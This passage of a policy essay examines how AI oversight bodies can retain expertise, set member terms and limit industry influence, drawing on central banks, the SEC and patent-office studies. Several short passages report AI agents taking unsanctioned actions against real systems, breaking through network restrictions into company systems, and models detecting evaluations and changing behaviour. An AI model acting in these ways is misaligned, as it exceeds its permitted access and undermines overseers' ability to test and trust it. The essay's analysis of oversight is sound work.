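The pizza stores also learned from other stores with the same owner, but not from stores with different owners. Likewise, each national AI institute is run by its own government. The institutes belong to an international network on measuring and evaluating advanced AI, but occasional meetings may pass on much less knowledge than a shared employer would.

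### What central banks lost and what they kept

UK inflation reached 11.1 percent in October 2022, the highest for 41 years. Someone who had joined the Bank of England at 22 when prices last rose that fast would have been 63, so hardly anyone there had done the job in such conditions. Staff could read about the 1970s, but reading may be a weak substitute for experience. Malmendier and colleagues found that the inflation Federal Reserve policymakers had lived through was reflected even in the tone of their speeches.

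Financial panics pose a similar problem because they are common worldwide but rare in any one country. Timothy Geithner, who ran the New York Fed in 2008 and then the US Treasury, told an interviewer that there "certainly wasn't" much institutional memory of them at either the Treasury or the Fed. Inter Press Service reported in January 2019 that central banks from China, Europe, Japan and the United States had since sent people to a two-week workshop, whose organisers planned an online tool for officials in the middle of a crisis. The tool would also cover mistakes, such as Ireland's guarantee of its banks' liabilities, which turned a bank run into a government debt crisis.

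AI bodies already have experience they could pool in the same way. According to Schwab and colleagues, the UK AI Security Institute published an account in July 2026 of 19 occasions, in ten evaluation runs, when AI agents took unsanctioned action against real systems or people. Two developers published similar accounts that month. An institute abroad that has never seen such an event would learn a lot from the logs.

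Central banks mostly keep their knowledge in research departments. White's *Selected aspects of management and organisational structures*, a chapter of the BIS study of central bank governance, compares two ways to organise them. Australia, Belgium, Israel and the Netherlands kept a separate research unit, which protects long projects from urgent requests. Singapore and the Federal Reserve mixed research with policy work, so findings reached policymakers more easily. White thinks mixing may suit small central banks best, because splitting the staff can leave both groups too small. The same reasoning applies to a new AI commission.

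A research department can stay well staffed while its tools decay. After the inflation surge, Ben Bernanke reviewed the Bank of England's forecasting in *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England* (2024). A little over half of the forecast staff had master's degrees, and about a third had doctorates. But some of the key software was out of date, and years of makeshift fixes had made the system unwieldy. Bernanke wanted the Bank to repair it before making most of his other proposed changes.

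Stockton (2012), in *Review of the Monetary Policy Committee's Forecasting Capability*, examined the same function less than twelve years before Bernanke did, reading the committee's papers and sitting in on its meetings. One outside review a decade is evidently not enough. The Bank of England replied to Bernanke that continually improving its tools should be a priority, and it was already rebuilding its main model.

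Bernanke also points out that people who work with a model for years learn its blind spots and adjust its output for them. When they leave, the model still runs, but nobody knows when to distrust it. He suggests a warning sign that would also work for an AI body. If forecasts keep missing in the same direction, the forecasters misunderstand something. An overseer who underestimates the capabilities of three new AI models in a row has the same problem.

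### Staff at the AI bodies

The UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the EU AI Office do much of the technical work in public AI oversight. By 2025 the UK institute had more than 100 technical staff. The European Commission had planned for 140 people at the AI Office in 2024, and a year later, according to its website, the office had more than 125, including lawyers and administrators.

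Both the UK and US institutes changed leaders in 2025. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US institute, left in February after a year in the job, about two weeks after the presidency changed hands. In June the Commerce Department renamed the institute, dropping the word "safety". Oliver Ilott had led the UK institute since it was a taskforce in 2023, but by the end of 2025 it had an interim director, Adam Beaumont, from the intelligence agency GCHQ. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, stayed on, which probably helped continuity more than any handover document.

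Pay is the obvious obstacle to keeping researchers. In 2025 the UK institute advertised research jobs at £65,000 to £145,000. The top salary was worth less than $200,000, and the main US federal pay scale stopped at $195,200 that year. Anthropic was advertising research jobs at salaries starting from about $315,000, not including any shares.

A gap that size doesn't mean everyone will leave, since some people prefer public work. But a team loses experience quickly when people stay only a few years. If everyone on a technical team of 100 stayed for exactly three years, about 33 would leave every year, and the average person would have been there for 18 months. The Commission advertised its first technology specialists' posts as contract jobs, which EU staff rules generally limit to six years in the Commission's own departments. So even people who want to stay may have to go, and the AI Office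 will lose some of its most experienced testers because of this rule from 2030.

Most of the evaluation bodies in the survey by Schwab and colleagues can't act on their findings. Such a body has little to offer except what its staff know.

### Recorded reasons and handovers

A new commission can start recording the reasons for its decisions at its first meeting, with almost no effort. A useful record gives the evidence, the options members rejected and what would have changed their minds. Suppose commissioners approve a model because testers could not get it to carry out a cyberattack without help. If they record that reason, their successors will know to reopen the approval when an update gives the model that ability.

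Courts have always kept their knowledge in this form. Dickinson (2026) argues in *Law Proofing the Future* that most new technology should be left to them, because general legal principles, developed case by case, adapt better than special rules for AI. Dickinson also argues that regulators can't gather enough fast-changing information, and that those without expertise turn to the industry for it. This dependence on industry is also a good argument for giving an AI body its own experts. But courts mostly act after someone has been harmed, which is late for a dangerous model.

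A commission could also keep relying on written reasons after they are out of date, for example by citing a 2027 decision about systems that no longer exist. Dickinson describes a similar problem in agencies, which stop updating rules once the procedure for changing them becomes too burdensome. If each decision's technical findings expired after a set period, perhaps two years, members would have to review them.

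Records can discourage frank discussion too. The Federal Reserve publishes full transcripts of its rate-setting meetings after five years. Ellen Meade and David Stasavage found that members voiced less disagreement with the chair after they learned in 1993 that the transcripts would become public. An AI commission must also protect commercial secrets, so it needs a full confidential file for future members and a shorter public one. If the full file shows no disagreement before a split vote, members are debating off the record.

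When old and new members overlap, the new ones learn things nobody wrote down. The law could let an incoming member attend meetings without a vote for the last three months of a predecessor's term. With five-year terms, this would add about 5 percent to total spending on members' pay. Pablo Hernández de Cos will have about ten weeks between the leaders' agreement to make him president of the European Central Bank and Christine Lagarde's departure.

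The earlier calculation of expertise gives a rough idea of how much a handover helps. Suppose a good handover gives newcomers half of their knowledge of the job on the first day, instead of none. With the same two-year half-life and six-month vacancy, the score for a five-year term rises from 1.21 to 1.28. This increase is less than a third of the gain from yearly training that restores half of what members have lost. The best term also shortens, from between four and five years to about three and a half, because each change of member wastes less expertise.

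Overlap between outgoing and incoming members is least necessary where terms are staggered, because newcomers join colleagues who already know the job. The EU's Scientific Panel and the UN panel need it most because their members' terms all end together. Both could name successors early and let them observe the last few months of work.

Handovers fail when a member resigns suddenly, or when the departing member and the successor belong to rival parties and barely speak. The newcomer then relies on the staff for everything. Bank of England members began to dissent more after about a year, so a body where newcomers take three years to disagree with anyone should look at its handovers.

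### Study time and secondments

Members and staff both need paid study time to keep their frontier knowledge current. In 2001, cheap housing loans were the leading benefit central banks offered on top of pay, but by 2007 subsidised training, sabbaticals and similar help had overtaken them, according to a survey that White cites.

Study time usually gives way to urgent work, because nobody complains when a commissioner with three decisions due this month postpones a course. The law should therefore set a minimum number of study days, and the body should publish how many each member took. But attendance is a weak measure of whether members' knowledge is up to date. Members could instead run a current AI evaluation themselves once a year, with staff watching, and explain the result to their colleagues, which would show who has fallen behind.

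Secondments bring in people who already know the current systems. Under the US Intergovernmental Personnel Act, a federal agency can borrow a university researcher for two years and extend this for two more, but it can't borrow from a company this way. EU institutions take national officials for up to four years. Borrowed staff can keep the salaries from their home employers, which avoids some of the problems with public pay.

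Secondees take their knowledge with them when they leave. A university researcher may build a test for biological risks, run it for 18 months and go home, leaving nobody who can update it. The body should pair each secondee with a permanent employee and reserve the last few months of the secondment for handing over the work. Signs of trouble include former secondees still getting calls about how their work runs, or most of the senior technical staff being on loan. Secondees from AI companies also bring their employers' interests.

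### Technical grades, pay and tools

Good specialists in government often have to give up their specialist work to be promoted. A British policy official told Allott, in *Civil Service World*, that civil servants have to "move on to move up", and called this a significant block to institutional memory. A technical career grade lets testers gain seniority and a higher salary while still testing.

The UK institute does part of this through pay. Its advertised packages combined an ordinary civil service salary with a technical allowance. In the largest package, £145,000, the allowance made up more than half. White describes similar arrangements at central banks, some of which created special pay streams for scarce specialists. The New York Fed was introducing retention contracts, which pay extra to key people who stay until the contract ends. At the Reserve Bank of Australia, 35 percent of staff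 were on fixed-term contracts, and the bank raised pay to make up for the lost job security.

White also found that the governor's salary often caps what other staff can earn. Only a few central banks, including those of Brazil and Israel and the Federal Reserve Board, paid some staff more than their head. An AI law should expressly allow staff to earn more than commissioners, because a commissioner's salary will rarely attract a senior machine-learning engineer.

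Special pay can cause resentment among lawyers and inspectors who work equally hard for less. It can also fail to keep the right people, and the total number of departures may hide this. If eight of every ten people who leave have three to five years' experience, the body is training staff for the companies. The Institute for Government, a British think tank, has suggested holding department heads to account for targets on staff turnover. Such a target would work better for an AI body if it counted only technical staff who had completed their first two years.

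Evaluation tools can preserve knowledge without depending on any one person. The UK institute released Inspect, its software for running tests on AI models, as open source in May 2024. Outsiders can use it, report faults and improve it, so it could survive even if everyone who wrote it left. The reasons for each test need preserving as well. A successor who finds a pass mark of 20 percent needs to know whether it came from an experiment or a compromise.

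AI tests age faster than economic models do. Once the best systems score close to 100 percent, a test no longer tells them apart. Some models also detect that they are being evaluated and change their behaviour. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost 2026) argues that full access to a model's internal settings and training logs does not solve that problem. Old tests can do harm because they keep producing reassuring numbers. Every year, a body should have people who did not write the tests rerun a sample of them. If they can't reproduce the old result, or every recent model passes, the test needs replacing.

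### Who holds the power

One objection to all of these methods is that they strengthen the staff. If commissioners leave every four or five years and the chief scientist stays for 15, the chief scientist may end up running the commission. Staff write the options, choose the tests and remember the precedents, and new commissioners can't easily tell which choices the staff have already made for them.

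Sean Gailmard and John Patty explained in 2007 why this can be the price of expertise. Learning a policy field takes effort, and officials will make the effort only if they can use what they learn. In a simplified form, an official studies if

*β* × (1 − *r*) × *s* × *T* > *c*

where *β* is how much the official cares about the policy, *r* is the chance that superiors overrule the advice, *s* is how much each year's decisions improve when the official is well informed, *T* is the number of years in the job, and *c* is the cost of learning. Members who overrule their staff half the time halve the reward for becoming an expert. Officials who don't care about the policy never study, however long they stay. Gailmard and Patty call them slackers, and call the others zealots. A legislature that wants expertise therefore has to give secure jobs and some discretion to people with strong views of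 their own.

Their argument assumes that the expertise is worth little outside government. AI expertise is worth a great deal to companies, so even officials with no interest in policy have a reason to acquire it and then leave for a better job. Secure employment alone won't keep them. An AI body may therefore retain the people who care most about its mission, and their views on AI risk will probably be stronger than the public's.

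How much this matters depends on what the staff decide. Deferring to staff on technical questions can be sensible, as the Fed's forecasts showed, but members should decide how much risk to accept. Staff can make that decision themselves through a technical choice, such as setting a pass mark so strict that every model fails. Members should see at least two options for each pass mark and approve one by recorded vote.

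Permanent staff can also strengthen the chair. In 51 percent of the 47 central banks in White's survey, the governor alone was responsible for managing the bank, though newer laws were slightly more likely to give the job to a board. The chair of an American commission already controls the staff, and becomes more powerful when permanent staff hold the institution's knowledge. Ordinary members can then get that knowledge only through the chair, whom they may want to oppose.

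The Bank of England's outside members complained in 1999 that they couldn't get enough research help, and the Bank then gave them their own economists. An AI commission could give each member a technical adviser and let all members read the decision files and run the tests without asking the chair. A majority of members, not the chair alone, should appoint and dismiss the chief scientist. A renewable term of six or seven years would keep the chief scientist in place longer than most members and give members a regular chance to choose someone else.

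## Limiting industry influence before, during and after a term

Even with a personal adviser and full access to the files, an AI commissioner gets most facts about a new model from the company that built it. The commissioner may also have worked for that company or hope to work there later. Single terms and protection from dismissal do little to limit the company's influence, because they guard mainly against pressure from governments.

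### How influence reaches a member

People who join an oversight body from a developer bring its habits of thought, and they have friends there and often own shares. They may accept a risk because everyone at their old company did, while someone who resigned in protest may lean the other way. *Revolving Elites* (Cox and Thomas, 2019) called the research on staff who leave the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) for industry inconclusive. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025), Cox and Thomas worry instead that the heads of the SEC's divisions may expose it to cultural biases. A division head sets priorities for many people, so their assumptions can affect more of the agency's work than a junior lawyer's hopes of an industry job.

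Members with no industry past still depend on companies for information. Between May and July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was training and testing got round network restrictions and broke into parts of its own systems and another company's. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that OpenAI's engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic in May but understood what it meant only after an audit in July. An outside overseer would have had to wait for OpenAI to notice the problem and then report it. A former insider may cope better with this dependence than a career academic, because the insider knows which logs to ask for.

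Over years of meetings, whether in one long term or several renewed ones, a member may become familiar enough with a company's head of safety to accept an explanation that a newcomer would check. Huang and Hilary similarly attributed the worse performance of long-serving company directors to a loss of independence.

Members also need work after their terms, and in AI the best-paid offers will come from the companies they oversee. Short terms make this problem worse, but long terms give members more time to grow close to a company. The table is based on a hypothetical commission with five staggered seats, whose members all serve full terms.

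| Term | Members leaving in ten years | Share of members in their last year | Average time served so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two years | 25 | 50 percent | 1 year |
| Five years | 10 | 20 percent | 2½ years |
| Eight years | About 6 | 13 percent | 4 years |
| Fourteen years | About 4 | 7 percent | 7 years |

With two-year terms, half the commission would be looking for work at any given time. How much that matters depends on whether officials favour the companies that might hire them.

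### What studies of the revolving door found

The clearest evidence that the prospect of an industry job influences officials' decisions comes from the US patent office. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) matched just over a million patent applications to the examiners who decided them and the law firms that later hired some of those examiners. Firms that file applications for inventors like to recruit examiners and pay much more than the office does. Supervisors are supposed to check junior examiners' work but mostly approve it with little scrutiny.

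The patent office assigns applications to examiners more or less at random within each technical field, so examiners can't choose easy applications from a favourite firm. Tabakovic and Wollmann could therefore compare how the same examiner treated a future employer and other firms, while accounting for differences in the quality of firms' applications.

Patent examiners granted between 12.6 and 17.6 percent more patents to firms that later hired them, or about nine to twelve extra patents per hundred applications. They also granted about five more patents per hundred applications to other firms in the same postal district as their eventual employer, which might equally have hired them. The favouritism was strongest in years when firms were hiring many examiners.

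Another possible explanation is that examiners who happened to receive good applications from a firm came to like it and then applied for a job there. To test this, Tabakovic and Wollmann looked at where examiners had gone to university, which predicts where they later want to work. Examiners who went on to join a firm had favoured firms near their old university, but those who stayed at the office had not. Patents that examiners granted to their future employers also received 21 to 27 percent fewer citations from later inventors, which suggests that weaker inventions were being approved.

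Lawyers at the SEC behaved differently. *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?* (deHaan, Koh and colleagues, 2014) followed 336 of them through 284 civil cases about false company accounts between 1990 and 2007. By the end of the study, 31 percent had left for private law firms. The paper measured toughness by the money the SEC won, whether it referred the case for criminal prosecution, and whether it charged the chief executive personally.

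SEC lawyers who left for private firms had on average been no softer than their colleagues, and those who joined firms that often defend clients against the SEC had been tougher. Recruits to a firm at the 75th percentile for this specialisation had won 28 percent more in damages than recruits to a median firm, and were about 7 percent more likely to have charged the chief executive. deHaan and colleagues suggest that lawyers who want a job in defence work show their skill by winning.

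They also looked for weaker enforcement in six situations where lawyers should be most tempted to go easy. They found some among lawyers based in Washington and those who joined firms with many former SEC staff, though only on some measures. They found none in lawyers' last year at the agency. Lawyers who had come to the SEC from private firms did not get different results from their colleagues either, although that sample was smaller.

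The study covers only cases that the SEC decided to bring. A lawyer could help a company earlier by letting an investigation lapse. Michael Smallberg, an investigator at the Project On Government Oversight, told The New York Times that his group had found contacts between current and former SEC staff long before cases reached litigation. According to an article in ProMarket, SEC lawyers don't move to the firms that sue companies on behalf of investors, though the work is similar and can be very lucrative. All the tempting job offers therefore come from the companies' side, as they mostly would in AI.

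*The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) used online CVs to track the careers of more than 35,000 current and former regulators (sample size from Cochrane, 2014). More supervisors left for banks when enforcement was strict, the opposite of the pattern expected if they traded leniency for jobs. The paper's preferred explanation is "regulatory schooling", meaning that banks pay for people who understand the rules, and pay most when the rules are strictly enforced. This also creates a problem, because it gives supervisors a reason to like complicated rules. The study compares whole states, so it wouldn't detect a few supervisors doing favours for particular banks.

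The three results are more consistent than they seem, because patent examiners and SEC lawyers work under different conditions. A patent examiner decides almost alone, in a file that few outsiders will read, and the only party paying close attention is the firm applying for the patent. An SEC lawyer works in open court, where defence firms can see which lawyers are good. A commissioner who approves a model on the basis of confidential tests is in much the same position as the examiner. The studies therefore give an AI body good reasons to assign reviewers at random, have two people sign each approval, and publish the reasons for it, all of which it could do without losing recruits.

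### Why excluding industry people is costly

A blanket ban on people from industry would solve part of the problem, but it would also exclude many experts. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group that focuses on risks from advanced technology, noted in its *EU Scientific Panel Feedback* (2024) that expertise on AI risks is scarce worldwide. ChatGPT has existed for four years, so a rule that barred anyone employed by a leading developer in the past five would exclude nearly everyone who has helped to build a system like it.

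In April 2026, the US Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and then Anthropic, to direct CAISI, the government's AI testing centre. According to a Washington Post report summarised in Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026), Burns started on a Monday and the White House forced him out that Thursday because officials were concerned about his work for Anthropic. But Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, describes Burns as still going through the hiring process when the department picked someone else. At the time, Anthropic was in a dispute with the Pentagon after refusing it unrestricted use of its models.

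Burns's replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in the first Trump administration. In July, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Fall was resigning after three months. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that by November the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Nobody can say whether Burns would have done better, and Fall's departure may have been unrelated to how the job was filled.

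Officials could legitimately question the appointment of someone who would test a former employer's models. But the reported concern was that the government was fighting the company, not that the company might have too much influence. A written rule would have helped to separate the two concerns. If the law had required a director from industry to sell any shares and stay out of the former employer's cases for a year, Burns could have complied, and the White House would have needed another reason to remove him. It could still have done so, since the director has no protection from dismissal.

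### Rules for joining and serving

Disclosure is the least burdensome rule, and the others depend on it. A useful declaration covers shares, consulting work, research grants and free computing time from developers, and the interests of close family. It should also cover dealings with developers as a customer. Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist, helped Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences get access to Anthropic's Claude as its senior adviser on AI. The Harvard Crimson reported in *Former Harvard AI Adviser Joins Anthropic Oversight Trust Weeks After Stepping Down* (2026) that he joined Anthropic's trust less than three weeks after the faculty announced he was stepping down. He also remains on the faculty's committee on generative AI. Nothing suggests that he acted improperly, but a form covering only jobs and shares would miss the connection.

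Members should also have to report negotiations for private jobs. Senior US officials must tell their ethics office within three business days of starting such negotiations, and must then stay out of matters that affect the prospective employer. This rule covers the last year of a short term, when members are most vulnerable to industry influence. It won't catch a member who hints at interest in a job but waits until the term ends to negotiate.

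Divestment, meaning the sale of shares and similar interests, matters more in AI than in most industries because researchers receive much of their pay in shares. Staying out of one company's cases is not enough for a member who still owns part of it, because decisions against rivals and general rules for all developers can also affect the value of those shares. Shares in an unlisted company may be hard to sell, and a sale can bring a large tax bill, though US law lets officials postpone the tax if they sell to avoid a conflict of interest.

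Some recruits would have to give up shares that have not yet vested, or become theirs to keep. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 over AI safety, told Axios that he left two months before any of his shares would have vested. Few people will make that sacrifice for a government job. A developer could offer to release the shares early, but the new commissioner would then be indebted to it. Under US ethics rules, an official who accepts a special payment of more than $10,000 from a former employer must stay out of matters involving that employer for two years. An AI law could copy that rule, or the government could compensate recruits for the shares they lose.

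Recusal, or staying out of a case because of a conflict, keeps an expert's knowledge available for all other work, while a waiting period before office lets some of that knowledge go out of date. If a one-year wait means a year away from current systems, and frontier knowledge halves every two years as in the earlier calculation, a newcomer starts with 71 percent of it. The score for a five-year term then falls from 1.21 to 1.08, a larger loss than any plausible gain from changing the term's length. A recruit from industry should therefore start at once and stay out of the former employer's cases for a year or two.

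Recusal works only if enough members are left to decide. On a five-member commission with a quorum of three, two former employees of the same developer could step aside and leave a quorum. If there were three, the commission could not hear that developer's cases. The most former employees a commission can safely have from any one firm is the number of seats minus the quorum. In this example that is two, and a limit of one would leave room for an illness or a vacancy.

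### Rules for leaving

A waiting period after office stops a member from going straight to a company the body oversees, but its effect depends on the details. For one year after leaving, senior SEC officials may not appear before the agency on a client's behalf. When Robert Khuzami, its former head of enforcement, joined a large law firm, POGO's *Former SEC Enforcer Joins Major Law Firm* pointed out that he could still advise colleagues and their clients behind the scenes. Lower-ranking staff may represent clients before the agency as soon as they leave, except in matters they worked on or were responsible for, but must file a notice if they plan to do so within their first two years out. Chicago Booth's *Should We Stop the Revolving Door?* reports that former SEC staff filed 789 such notices in five years, some within days of leaving.

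After their term, members of an AI oversight body have to be barred from paid work of any kind for developers they oversaw. Banning only appearances before the body would not be enough, because a developer would hire a former commissioner to explain how the body's tests work and which results worry its staff, which requires no meeting with the commission. One year is a reasonable length for the ban, because by then the body will have replaced many of its tests.

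The Federal Reserve Act bars governors from working for a bank in the Federal Reserve System for two years after they leave, unless they served the full term to which the president appointed them. A full term is 14 years, and few governors serve that long, so the exemption seldom helps those who start a new term. With five-year terms, it would be a real incentive to stay. But it also lets the longest-serving members, who may be closest to the industry, leave without a wait. An AI law could keep the incentive and still require every member to wait, for one year after a full term and two after an early departure.

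Tabakovic and Wollmann, despite their findings, caution that waiting periods could keep talented people away, and that the prospect of a later job may make examiners work harder. Bank regulators were struggling to keep people even without stricter rules. Chicago Booth's *How "Revolving Doors" between Banks and Regulators Could Improve Oversight* reports that 88 percent of those who started in bank regulation in 1988 were still in it three years later, compared with 64 percent of those who started in 2008, and that the best educated left soonest.

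An unpaid wait after leaving office costs members more per year served when terms are short. As a rough example, suppose a member could earn $315,000 at a developer, the starting salary that Anthropic advertised for research jobs in 2025, and must spend a year without pay after leaving office. Over a five-year term, the loss is $63,000 for each year served, about a third of the top rate on the main US federal pay scale. Over a two-year term, it is $157,500 a year, about four-fifths of that rate. An unpaid wait that a five-year member might accept would make a two-year post almost impossible to fill from industry.

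Paid leave during the wait removes much of the loss. If the government kept paying the $195,200 salary, the five-year member would lose about $24,000 for each year served. The extra public cost, as a share of members' pay, is the length of the wait divided by the length of the term, so a one-year wait adds 20 percent with five-year terms and 50 percent with two-year terms. A five-seat commission with five-year terms would pay one extra salary a year, which is small next to the cost of one decision captured by industry.

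Unpaid waiting periods would favor professors and people near retirement, who give up little by waiting, and leave the body with fewer members who had recently built a model. The law should therefore pay former members while they wait, but only those who can show an offer that the ban prevents them from accepting, because members who retire or return to a university don't need the money. The European Union already pays its former commissioners an allowance of 40 to 65 percent of their basic salary for up to two years.

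### How the EU and UN panels measure up

The European Commission's regulation bars members of the EU's Scientific Panel from working for AI providers "throughout the term of office", but sets no waiting period before or after it. A researcher could leave a developer the day before joining the panel, help write an alert about a rival's model in the last months of the term, and go to work for either company as soon as the term ended. Only the duty of confidentiality continues after the term.

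The regulation forbids employment and contracts that could affect an expert's independence, but it doesn't mention shares. Experts must declare any shares they hold, and the Commission then decides what to do. The declarations are public, as the Future of Life Institute had urged. The institute wanted them published within two weeks, but the regulation only requires publication without undue delay.

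The ban also covers providers of any AI system, however small. Under the AI Act, a university that puts its own chatbot into service could count as a provider, so a strict reading would exclude some of the professors the panel needs. A ban limited to developers of general-purpose models and the companies that invest heavily in them would do more good.

Conflicts of interest affect which tasks the Commission gives an expert, but the panel's rules of procedure govern a conflicted expert's vote on an alert. An expert who steps aside makes an alert as hard to pass as one who fails to vote. If 12 of the 60 experts stepped aside, an alert would still need 31 votes from the remaining 48, or 65 percent. The Commission should count the majority only among members free to vote.

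A narrow waiting period would suit the panel best. An expert who had led or contributed to the panel's work on a company's model could not take a job at that company for one year. Most experts have university posts to return to, so the rule would deter few of them from serving, and the rest of the 60 would be free to work anywhere.

The UN panel relies on disclosure. Candidates must declare all financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest when nominated and keep the information up to date if appointed. The UN General Assembly's resolution doesn't forbid members from working for an AI company, and doesn't specify who reviews the declarations, whether the public can see them, or what happens if one is false.

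Letting industry scientists take part is sensible for a panel that summarises research and can't bind anyone, since they know things that outsiders don't. The resolution allows no more than two selected candidates with the same affiliation, which limits any one company to 5 percent of the seats. But ten companies with two members each could fill half the panel. The limit also applies only at selection, so several members could move to the same developer during their three-year terms without breaking it. The General Assembly could close both gaps at its 2027–28 review by capping the total number of members from industry and applying the limits throughout the term. It should also require the panel to publish each member's declaration of interests beside the annual report, so readers can check who wrote about what.

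## Three complete designs compared

A poor rule on vacancies can undo a good rule on the length of terms, so a drafter has to test the rules together. In the three illustrative designs below, the government appoints the voting members, the legislature confirms them, and a replacement serves only the rest of the term. Each body opens in January 2028, and its first members draw lots for terms of different lengths.

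Design one is a *five-year commission*. It has five members, the government can renew each of them once, and one term ends every year.

The second design is a *14-year board*, modelled on the Federal Reserve. Its seven members serve single 14-year terms, and one term ends every two years.

Design three is a *divided body*. Five deciding members serve single ten-year terms and vote on licences, fines and rules. A technical panel of 24 experts advises them. The experts serve three-year terms, renewable once, and eight terms end each year. A national academy of sciences chooses the experts, so the government does not fill those seats. Permanent staff run the tests and keep the files.

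### The calendars

The table shows which seats come up each January. The letters stand for the panel's three groups of eight.

| January | Five-year commission | 14-year board | Divided body: deciding members | Divided body: panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | All five start, for 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 years | All seven start, for 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, 12 and 14 years | All five start, for 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 years | All 24 start, for 1, 2 or 3 years |
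| 2029 | Seat 1 | None | None | Group A |
| 2030 | Seat 2 | Seat 1 | Seat 1 | Group B |
| 2031 | Seat 3 | None | None | Group C |
| 2032 | Seat 4 | Seat 2 | Seat 2 | Group A |
| 2033 | Seat 5 | None | None | Group B |
| 2034 | Seat 1 | Seat 3 | Seat 3 | Group C |
| 2035 | Seat 2 | None | None | Group A |
| 2036 | Seat 3 | Seat 4 | Seat 4 | Group B |
| 2037 | Seat 4 | None | None | Group C |
| 2038 | Seat 5 | Seat 5 | Seat 5 | Group A |

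The last two founding members of the 14-year board leave in 2040 and 2042. On the two bodies with single terms, members who draw a term less than half the normal length can serve again. This applies to three people on the 14-year board and two on the divided body.

Even when terms end on an even schedule, renewals can make new people arrive unevenly. If the academy renewed every panel expert it could, eight newcomers would join in each of 2032, 2033 and 2034, and then none until 2038. If the government renewed everyone on the five-year commission once, newcomers would arrive each year from 2034 to 2038, and then none until 2044.

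The panel can avoid this with a limit on renewals. If the academy may renew at most four of the eight experts whose terms end each year, at least four newcomers will join every January. Only one term ends each year on the five-year commission, so a similar limit can't work there.

### The tests

The table applies the same tests to each design. In the test of early exits, everyone who starts a full term leaves halfway through, and a replacement serves the rest. The dismissal test assumes, as before, that each later election has an even chance of bringing in a president who dismisses everyone. In the test of a sudden jump in AI capability, a new kind of system appears in mid-2033 and makes much of what members know obsolete. In the last two tests, one developer tries to place its friends on the body.

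| Test | Five-year commission | 14-year board | Divided body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seats a four-year government fills | 4 of 5 | 2 of 7 | 2 of 5 |
| Seats an eight-year government fills | All 5 | 4 of 7 | 4 of 5 |
| When the founding government's appointees lose their majority, if it leaves office at the end of 2031 | January 2034 | January 2038 | January 2036 |
| Seats a four-year government fills if members leave halfway | All 5 | 4 of 7 | 4 of 5 |
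| Average service under dismissal at will | 4½ of 5 years | 7¼ of 14 years | 6½ of 10 years |
| When most voting members will have joined since the 2033 jump | January 2036 at the earliest | January 2040 | January 2038, but at least half the panel by January 2036 |
| Time from a developer's first friendly member to a majority, if it wins every vacancy | 2 years | 6 years | 4 years |
| How long one friendly member stays | 5 years, or 10 with renewal | 14 years | 10 years |

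The five-year commission gives every government a majority within three years. That would suit a body meant to carry out government policy, or one whose members the president can dismiss anyway, as in the United States. Five-year terms also score best on expertise of the three lengths if members get no training. But one member is always within a year of needing the government's approval to stay.

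The 14-year board resists a four-year government best if its members serve full terms, but Katz and Miran count only two Federal Reserve governors who have ever done so. If everyone left after five years, as the median governor has, a four-year government would fill about 80 percent of the seats on all three bodies. The 14-year board is also the slowest to recover from the jump in 2033, because members appointed before it would hold the majority for more than six years.

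The divided body falls between the other two on most tests and does better on the jump, because new experts reach the panel every January. Its main weakness is members leaving early. If they leave halfway through their terms, a four-year government's turnover share rises from 40 to 80 percent, the same as on the five-year commission when nobody leaves early. The panel can't make up for this because it has no vote.

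Deciding members can also ignore or misread the panel. Suppose the experts report that a model did nothing dangerous in testing, but that it may have recognised that it was being tested. A deciding member who last worked with AI systems eight years ago might take that as a pass. One safeguard is for a deciding member to restate the finding in writing before the vote, so that the panel can correct any misunderstanding.

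A 2023 bill in the U.S. Congress proposed a five-member commission to regulate digital platforms, advised by an 18-member council whose members would serve three-year terms, with a third of them changing each year. The commission could reject or alter any code of conduct the council recommended, but it would have to publish its reasons. This requirement makes it harder to ignore experts quietly, though a determined majority could still give the same vague reasons each time.

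The bill's procedure would be slow for AI. The council would take 180 to 360 days to vote on a code, and the public would then have 45 to 90 days to comment. The commission would therefore wait seven to 15 months before it could decide. At the recent pace, the leading AI model would change at least four times in that period. A panel that advises on AI needs a faster route for urgent findings, with a deadline of perhaps two weeks for the deciding members to reply.

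The panel is also the part of the divided body where a developer could most easily place its own people, because eight seats open every year and many of the best candidates work in the industry. If one developer's people filled every vacancy, they would hold 16 of the 24 seats after two annual rounds. The law should therefore limit each developer to two current or recent employees on the panel and apply the limit throughout the term.

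The platform bill took the opposite approach and gave industry six of the council's 18 seats. It also required either the chair or the vice-chair to be an industry representative. Reserved seats make it clear whom the members represent, but on an AI panel they would give developers a permanent say in how the panel interprets their own test results.

### Trustees who choose the experts

In the divided body, people with long terms make the decisions and experts with short terms advise them. In *Institutions for Monetary Stability*, Romer and Romer (1997) proposed the reverse for central banks. Politicians would appoint a board of trustees, and the trustees would appoint the experts who set monetary policy.

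Romer and Romer started from the view that many bad decisions came from ignorance. The Federal Reserve, for example, began to tighten its policy in November 1919, when little was known about how long such changes take to work. When nothing happened at once, it tightened again in January and June 1920, causing a severe downturn that it had largely not intended. Romer and Romer concluded that experts with up-to-date knowledge should decide, and that someone should be able to replace weak experts quickly. Short terms would allow that, but if politicians granted those terms, the experts would have to please them.

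The trustees solve this problem by standing between the government and the experts. They would serve long, non-renewable terms. The experts would serve short terms, such as staggered two-year terms, which the trustees could renew. A supermajority of trustees could also dismiss an expert early. The trustees would meet about every six months and have no other powers, so they couldn't take over policy. If a government can't appoint a majority of trustees while it is in office, it has almost no way to change policy before the next election.

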